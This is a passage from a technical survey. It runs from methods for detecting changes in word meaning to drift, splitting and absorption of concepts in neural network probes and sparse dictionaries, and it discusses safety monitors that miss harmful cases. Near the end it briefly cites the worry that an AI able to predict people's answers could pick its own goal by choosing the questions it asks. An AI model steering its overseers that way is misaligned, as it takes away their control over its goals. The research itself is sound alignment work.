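Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019) tested temporal referencing, a method that needs no alignment, in *Time-Out*. It trains one model on text from all periods but gives each word under study a separate vector for each period, such as "computer-1920" and "computer-1970". When a word under study appears as context for another word, it keeps its undated form, so all the dated vectors share one space.

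The comparison subtracts the average displacement in shuffled text from the average in real text. A larger difference means the method detects more real change relative to noise.

| Kind of vector | Separate models | Temporal referencing |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by predicting nearby words (skip-gram) | 0.033 | 0.059 |
| Calculated from counts of nearby words | 0.028 | 0.033 |

Count vectors need no fitted alignment, because each entry refers to a particular context word, so their small gain comes from pooling the text. The skip-gram gain is five times as large, and Dubossarsky and colleagues attribute the difference to alignment noise. This explanation assumes that pooling helps both kinds of vector about equally.

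They also introduced artificial changes of meaning, much as the full test proposed for neural networks would. They divided shuffled modern text into seven artificial periods and gradually gave some words the contexts of another word. Some pairs were related, such as "maker" and "creator", and others were not, such as "shoulders" and "horde". Control words became more frequent at the same rate but gained no new contexts. They classified a word as changed if its largest displacement fell in one of the middle four of the six steps between periods. If the largest displacement fell at a random step, this rule would correctly classify 67% of changed words and 33% of controls.

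| Words | Correct, aligned skip-gram | Correct, temporal referencing |
|---|---|---|
| New sense unrelated to the old one | 86% | 91% |
| New sense related to the old one | 78% | 78% |
| Control words | 37% | 57% |

The aligned model was barely better than chance on the control words, which suggests that alignment noise mainly caused false alarms. Avoiding alignment did not help with related senses, which are probably the closer analogy to a concept that shifts slightly.

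### SemEval-2020 Task 1

Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues (2020) ran *SemEval-2020 Task 1*, the first shared competition on detecting changes in word meaning that used human labels. They gave 33 teams 156 target words and text from two periods in English, German, Latin and Swedish. They paired words that dictionaries listed as changed with stable words of the same part of speech and similar frequency, then had annotators check both.

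The annotators judged individual uses of a word and did not have to decide whether its meaning had changed. For the three modern languages, they read pairs of sentences containing the word and rated how related the two uses were, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). An algorithm then grouped the uses into senses and counted each sense in each period. For Latin, annotators compared each use with dictionary definitions. In total, the annotation took about 100,000 judgements and 1,000 hours.

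The organisers illustrate the two subtasks with invented counts for "cell":

| Period | Chamber | Biology | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Later | 4 | 11 | 18 |

Subtask 1 asked whether a word had gained or lost a sense, which "cell" has. Subtask 2 asked teams to rank the words by how much the shares of their senses had changed. If *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of sense *i* in the two periods and *m*ᵢ is their average, the correct score is the Jensen–Shannon distance,

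*G* = √[½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)],

which runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. For "cell" it is 0.60. The two labels can disagree. The German word *Eintagsfliege* (mayfly) kept both its main senses, but the commoner one became rare and the other took over, so it counted as unchanged in subtask 1 and scored 0.66 in subtask 2.

The table gives the results of the overall winner of each subtask. The last column is the rank correlation with the human scores.

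| Language | Target words | Accuracy of always answering "no change" | Accuracy of winner, subtask 1 | Correlation of winner, subtask 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37 | 57% | 62% | 0.42 |
| German | 48 | 65% | 75% | 0.73 |
| Latin | 40 | 35% | 70% | 0.41 |
| Swedish | 31 | 74% | 68% | 0.55 |
| Average | – | 58% | 69% | 0.53 |

Pražák, Přibáň and colleagues (*UWB at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, 2020) won subtask 1. They aligned separate models with canonical correlation analysis and orthogonal maps, then compared cosines. The winner of subtask 2 used Procrustes alignment and straight-line distance. A team that skipped alignment and instead described each word by its distances to stable words came within 0.1 points of first place in subtask 1. A team using temporal referencing, which also avoids alignment, came third in subtask 1 and second in subtask 2. Avoiding alignment therefore worked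 about as well as aligning, although the teams differed in other ways.

All the top systems gave each word one vector per period. Systems that gave each occurrence its own contextual vector reached at most 64% accuracy and a correlation of 0.37. Frequency remained a problem even though the organisers had matched the words by frequency. Its correlation with predicted change exceeded 0.8 for a range of systems.

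The human labels also contain errors. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) point out that the labels depend on the grouping algorithm and its thresholds, and that agreement between annotators was only moderate, at 0.52 to 0.60 for the modern languages. They found strong evidence that the meaning of the German word *Seminar* had shifted from a university department towards its courses, though its official label is "no change". Preprocessing had also tagged some uses of the English verb "land" as the noun.

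### Contextual models since then

Contextual models have since outperformed the older methods. XL-LEXEME, a language model fine-tuned to tell whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, has a correlation of 0.757 on the English SemEval words, according to *ReFRAME or Remain* (2026). The best English result in the competition was 0.436. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) lists 0.774 for another method, SDML, and 0.667 for the best method without external knowledge. Part of the improvement therefore seems to come from labelled examples of word senses, which the competition did not allow.

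*CALE* (Liétard and Loiseau, 2025) extended this training to pairs of different words, such as "distinguish" and "recognize", that can express the same concept. Its models matched or beat XL-LEXEME in five of six languages. But even the best model was only 67% accurate at classifying whether two uses of one word had the same meaning, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector can apparently rank words well despite many mistakes on individual sentences, because it averages over many sentences.

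How the detector averages also matters. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) proposes matching each use of a word with a similar use from the other period. Suppose all the old uses lie at (1, 0), and 10% of the new ones have moved to (0, 1). The cosine distance between the average vectors is only 0.006. The average distance from a new use to its nearest old one is 0.1, while the average from an old use to its nearest new one is 0, which shows that the word gained a sense and lost none. With XL-LEXEME vectors, a one-to-one version of this matching reached an average correlation of 0.694 over seven languages, compared with 0.643 for the distance between averages.

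Most recently, Ezoe and Hisano (2026), in *Coupled Usage–Sense Processes*, modeled each word's uses as a mixture of groups and estimated how the groups move between periods. Their correlations were 0.746 on 46 English words and 0.815 on 50 German words. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval for the English correlation is about 0.58 to 0.85, so tests of this size cannot reliably rank the best methods.

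These scores also come from lists on which a large share of the words had changed meaning. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite a 2025 study by Umarova and colleagues, who found that in searches of whole vocabularies, many high-scoring words had changed topic rather than meaning. Such errors are likely when few words have changed. If 5% of words have changed and a detector is right 69% of the time on both changed and unchanged words, only about one in ten of the words it flags has changed. The same would apply to someone checking hundreds of probes after a routine update.

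### From words to concepts inside a network

The no-change control carries over most directly. A tester can split the anchor examples at random, fit a direction on each half at the same checkpoint and measure the angle between the two directions. If the direction turns no more than this between checkpoints, the change may be noise. For a control closer to the shuffled text, the tester can train a copy of the model on more text of the kind it has already seen, then measure the change in the same way.

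The counterpart of the frequency effect here is that a concept with few anchors will seem to drift more than one with many. Suppose activations within each class vary equally in 100 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the class means are 3 apart. Two difference-in-means directions fitted on separate sets of 50 positive and 50 negative anchors will have a cosine of about 9/(9 + 4) = 0.69, or an angle of 46 degrees, even though the representation hasn't changed. With 1,000 of each, the angle is about 12 degrees.

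Unlike a linguist, who has to compare different texts from 1900 and 2009, a tester can run exactly the same anchors through both checkpoints, so much of the sampling noise is common to both directions and cancels. Alignment noise is also easier to avoid, because successive checkpoints share coordinates. The blind spot in Kim and colleagues' method is less of a concern too. Each word vector has its own parameters, but a network's concepts share weights, so training on unrelated text can still move a concept's representation.

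The main difference between words and internal concepts is that a word keeps its spelling. "Cell" is the same string in 1900 and 2009, so the linguist knows which two vectors to compare and can find every use by searching. An internal concept has no such label, so the tester has to identify it in each checkpoint with an old direction, which may have drifted, or with labelled examples, whose selection partly determines what the tester finds. A correlation of 0.75 for words therefore can't be used to estimate how well the same measures would work on concepts.

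The annotation method may transfer better than the detectors. A tester could run one large pool of inputs through both checkpoints and treat the inputs that the readout flags as its "uses". Raters who don't know which checkpoint flagged each input would judge how related pairs of inputs are. The tester would then group the inputs by these ratings and compare each group's share between checkpoints. If a harm probe's flagged requests went from 60% weapons and 40% fraud to 60% weapons, 10% fraud and 30% harmless computing questions, *G* would be 0.47. Unlike a contrast set, this method doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what the probe might have started to detect.

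## When a concept has split, merged or lost its referent

Further training can improve a network and still leave a readout with no obvious successor. Suppose a probe for diamonds was fitted on mined diamonds and ordinary pebbles. After an update, the network also distinguishes natural diamonds from synthetic ones, which are made in factories but have the same carbon crystal structure, and from imitations such as cubic zirconia. Nobody specified whether synthetic diamonds or imitations count as diamonds, so the refitted probe has no right answer to recover.

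A revised model can also draw coarser or different distinctions than the old one, or lack the concept entirely. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that these are separate problems that differ in difficulty, although writers have usually treated them as one.

### What the old anchors still determine

The old anchors show that natural diamonds count and pebbles don't. Four possible successor concepts fit them: natural diamonds only, natural and synthetic, natural and simulated, or all three. Each additional unlabeled kind of stone doubles that number, and collecting more natural diamonds and pebbles does not reduce it.

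A refitted probe will still classify the new kinds, but the result may depend on incidental details of the representation, such as the scale of a coordinate. Suppose the network represents each object by three coordinates, for carbon crystal, mined origin and brilliance, each 1 or 0. A natural diamond is at (1, 1, 1), a synthetic one at (1, 0, 1), a simulated one at (0, 0, 1), a pebble at (0, 1, 0) and dull bottle glass at (0, 0, 0). The table gives the classifications from difference-in-means probes, with a threshold halfway between the class averages, if the network represents one coordinate at twice the scale.

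| Negative anchors | Coordinate at double scale | Synthetic | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pebbles | Brilliance | Flagged | Flagged |
| Pebbles | Carbon crystal | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Bottle glass | Mined origin | Not flagged | Not flagged |

All three probes have an AUROC of 1 on their anchors. In the second row, for example, *w* is (2, 0, 1), natural diamonds score 5, simulated ones score 1 and the threshold is 2.5. One label for each new kind would be enough to classify it if all stones of that kind should get the same label.

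When two concepts merge in the network, a probe for one can no longer separate it from the other. Suppose the probe is meant to find only natural diamonds, and an update removes the network's distinction between natural and synthetic diamonds. If half the negative anchors are synthetic diamonds and half are pebbles, the best possible AUROC is 0.75, because the probe ranks natural diamonds above all the pebbles but ties them with the synthetic ones. If all the negatives are pebbles, AUROC stays at 1 and the test doesn't detect the merger.

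### De Blanc's map between two models

De Blanc's method looks for a successor using only the structure of the old and new models. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to a state, and the agent receives an observation. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models, which share actions and observations.

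The method looks for two matrices. Each column of φ gives, for one new state, a probability distribution over the old states, and ψ does the same in the other direction. Translating a new state into the old model, acting there and translating back should give about the same result as acting in the new model. The reverse should also hold, and both models should predict the same observations. The method therefore minimises

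Σₓ [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ),

where *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *P* log(*P*/*Q*) over all entries. The last two terms follow de Blanc's description, because the matrix sizes in the paper's own formula don't match. If *U*(*i*) is the value of old state *i*, new state *j* receives the value Σᵢ *U*(*i*)φᵢⱼ.

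In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc searched for the map φ from random starting points and found several local optima. The table shows the best map from ten runs.

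| | New square 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right end keeps its value of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect. If the agent had instead wanted to stand on old square 3, new square 4 would be worth 1 and the middle square 0.496. The middle square matches old square 3 no better than it matches old square 2, so the method divides it between them.

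In other cases the answer depends on facts unrelated to the concept. Suppose the old model has two states, diamond and pebble, and a camera that shows whether an object sparkles. The new model has four states: natural diamond, synthetic diamond, simulated diamond and pebble. All three kinds of diamond sparkle, and no action changes any object. With one action, mapping all three kinds to "diamond" gives a total of 3.3, where lower is better, and moving one kind to "pebble" raises the total. With 20 such actions, the same map gives about 66, but a map that sends one kind to "pebble" with 95% probability gives about 61. The method therefore ranks the second map higher, even though it makes one kind of diamond nearly worthless and the choice of which kind is arbitrary. The transition terms are lower when the new states are divided evenly among the old ones, and each action adds those terms to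 the total again.

The method ignores the names of states by design, so it can't use the fact that someone called a state "diamond". De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models.

### Keeping a value when the theory changes

Even an exact definition can lose its referent. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) chose diamond as an imaginary agent's goal because physics makes clear what diamond is. *Ontology identification problem*, on the AI alignment reference website Arbital, describes what happens if such an agent can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms. When the agent sees evidence of nuclear physics, its simplest remaining explanation is that a giant computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside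 the simulation and ignores the diamonds around it.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default for such cases. Under this default, learning what things are made of should not change what anyone values. For example, someone who values diamonds should keep valuing them after learning that atoms have parts. The proposal is a norm and does not explain how to find diamonds in the new model of matter.

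It also gives no clear answer when the new theory separates things that the old one treated alike. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it can distinguish carbon-14 from ordinary carbon, which forms the same bonds but is lighter. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, and warns that redefining a category in terms of parts can decide such cases without anyone noticing. If several matches remain, Arbital recommends that the agent ask the programmers instead of pursuing a mixture.

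Unsigned comments on the same page object that the problem comes from writing the goal into a fixed model by hand. They argue that an agent that learned what a programmer is from experience could relearn it the same way under new physics. This is a good reply when the physics changes but the cases don't, and it explains why refitting on anchors usually works. It is weaker for carbon-14 or synthetic diamonds, because the agent may not have encountered any when it first learned the concept.

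### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

The researcher Stuart Armstrong assumes that concepts will keep breaking down. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview by Daniel Filan, Armstrong uses "model splintering" for the breakdown of the features on which someone built a goal, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the concept beyond that breakdown. The number of successors varies. Energy has one clear successor in relativity. The old idea of temperature has two, the physical quantity and the feeling of heat. Armstrong sees no real successor to the ancient Greek elements of air and fire, though the prediction that a rock thrown into a pond will sink still holds. Filan replies that people still agree on what air is in everyday life, so even a discarded theory can leave a usable concept for familiar cases.

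Armstrong's main practical suggestion is to use unlabelled data to find which candidates matter. Suppose a classifier trains on images of either two zeros or two ones, with one digit above the other. It could tell them apart by the top digit, the bottom digit or any single curve. If unlabelled images then appear with a zero above a one, the candidates worth separating are the top and bottom digits. Someone with a diamond probe could likewise fit several probes that all match the old anchors, then run them on new stones to see where they disagree. The disagreements show which stones need labels, but the correct labels have to be found some other way.

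*Reward splintering for AI design* measures how much the choice between candidate goals matters. It compares the best result for each goal, pursued separately, with the best result for a weighted mixture of them. Suppose a budget buys one natural diamond, ten synthetic ones or a hundred simulated ones. One goal counts only natural stones, another counts natural and synthetic stones, and a third counts all stones. If each goal's best result scores 1, pursuing them separately gives an average of 1. No single purchase averages more than 0.37 across the three goals, so the gap is 0.63. If one purchase were best for all three, the gap would be zero and there would be no need to choose between the goals.

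When the gap is large, the essay recommends caution or asking people. An agent that maximises its lowest score would buy the natural diamond, the only purchase worth anything under every candidate. Filan objects that caution fails if candidates can be opposites. For example, a high bank balance might be good under one candidate, but under another it might be good only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and bad afterwards, so the two would agree on nothing past that point. Armstrong answers that mixing is only a placeholder for a fuller method, and that one should ignore such reversals unless there is evidence for them. This seems right for blockchains, but it relies on knowing which new features are relevant, and Armstrong accepts that people currently supply that judgement.

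### Labels from people who know less than the model

The Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people who see only camera footage want to know whether the diamond is still there. A readout trained on their labels could learn to report what the AI's model represents, or to predict what someone watching the footage would believe. Both would fit the labels equally well if the footage never misled the labellers. Ontology mismatch makes it harder to learn to report what the AI's model represents, because that model may contain nothing that corresponds simply to a diamond.

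The same thing can happen with the diamond probe if labellers work from photographs. They may label simulated stones as diamonds, and more such labels would train the probe to detect brilliance. Adding anchors for new kinds therefore helps only if the labellers can tell the kinds apart.

*implications of automated ontology identification* raises a more basic objection to finding successors automatically. If the right extension of a concept depends on human values, a method that finds it from a narrow set of factual labels must get information about those values from somewhere, and the source needs explaining. One reply in the discussion is that the information comes from assuming that a true boundary exists and generalising cautiously towards it. The response is that a guarantee of safe generalisation would still need explaining. A readout can avoid part of this problem by returning "undecided"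 where the boundary is undefined. For example, it could flag natural diamonds, reject pebbles and leave the rest undecided.

### When only the dictionary has split

Sparse dictionaries can make a concept seem to split even when the network has not changed. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that becomes separate features for question marks, full stops and commas in a larger dictionary. It also cites a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the larger dictionary's features represent new concepts. The others represent concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

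A concept can split even when the data has no finer structure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data drawn from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 features had a lower training loss than the best two-feature dictionary over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

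In a related fault, absorption, a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that this can lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents "diamond" by the direction *w*₁ and adds *w*₂, at a right angle to it, for a synthetic one. Both directions have length 1. A dictionary with two features can use

strengths: *f*₁ = max(0, (*w*₁ − δ*w*₂) · *h*), *f*₂ = max(0, *w*₂ · *h*)

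decoders: *d*₁ = *w*₁, *d*₂ = *w*₂ + δ*w*₁

for any δ from 0 to 1, where *h* is the activation. For a natural diamond, *h* = *w*₁ and the strengths are 1 and 0. For a synthetic one, *h* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ and they are 1 − δ and 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)*w*₁ + *w*₂ + δ*w*₁ = *w*₁ + *w*₂,

which is exact for every δ. The strengths for a synthetic diamond add up to 2 − δ, so a penalty on their sum favours δ = 1, where the "diamond" feature ignores synthetic diamonds completely. If 30% of inputs are natural diamonds and 10% are synthetic, the average penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Lengthening the second decoder does not account for the whole saving. If the penalty multiplies each strength by its decoder's length, as in crosscoders, the cost of a synthetic diamond still falls from 2 to 1.41.

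*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the new categories is "none of the others". Here the feature that looks like "diamond" has become "diamond, but not synthetic".

The best evidence of absorption in a real network comes from spelling. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for words beginning with S did not respond to "short", while a feature specific to that word did. Deleting the specific feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the right first letter, but this effect disappeared when the S-direction was first removed from the feature. Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 35% across a range of dictionaries, with higher rates in larger and sparser ones. These rates depend on thresholds the researchers chose, and the tests cover only first letters.

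Dictionaries that are too small have the opposite fault, called hedging, in which one feature merges several correlated concepts. A merged feature can still be accurate if the network itself has merged those concepts.

A tester can check whether the network or the dictionary has changed by training dictionaries of several sizes on the old checkpoint. If "diamond" splits there too, the update didn't cause the split. The tester can also fit a probe on each checkpoint to separate natural from synthetic diamonds, then test both probes on new examples. If they work equally well, the old network already made the distinction. If only the new checkpoint's probe works, the update probably added it. Neither test shows whether later layers treat the two kinds differently. Testing that requires steering or patching. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that the split features in Makelov and colleagues'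 language-model experiment had distinct causal roles.

### Choosing a successor

The right successor depends on what the readout is for. Suppose 50 of every 100 sparkling stones the new checkpoint receives are natural, 30 are synthetic and 20 are simulated.

| Choice | Stones flagged | A use it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the core: natural only | 50 | Checking origin | Rejects stones with the same crystal |
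| Natural and synthetic | 80 | Finding stones for cutting tools | Loses the distinction of origin |
| Keep the union: all three | 100 | Finding anything someone could sell as a diamond | Flags imitations |
| Separate readouts | Each kind separately | Several uses at once | Needs labels for every kind |
| Suspend the readout on new kinds | 50, with 50 left undecided | Cases where the purpose is unclear | Someone has to review half the stones |

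For a safety monitor, keeping the union usually causes more false alarms, while keeping the core risks missing harmful cases. Suspending the monitor on a new kind of input is safe only if someone reviews those inputs or the system holds them back.

The old readout can stay if the candidates disagree on only one stone in 10,000, or if the user would do the same thing whichever was right. Otherwise, the tester can show the new kinds to the people who supplied the original labels. If they all agree that synthetic diamonds count, the concept already had a rule that the anchors missed, and new labels will fix the readout. If informed labellers remain divided, more labels will only measure their disagreement, and whoever is responsible for the readout has to choose. Arbital's *AI alignment* uses the term "Humean degree of freedom" for this dependence of a concept's borders on human values.

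The wording of the question can influence the answer. *Reward splintering for AI design* warns that an AI able to predict people's answers could choose its own goal by choosing what to ask. A tester who wants the old probe to pass could do the same to a lesser degree, since "Is this a real diamond?" and "Is this stone made of diamond?" may get different answers about a synthetic stone. The tester should fix the wording before seeing which answer favours which probe. After the choice, the old and new rules need separate names and separate anchor sets, or the change of rule will look like drift in the network in later comparisons.
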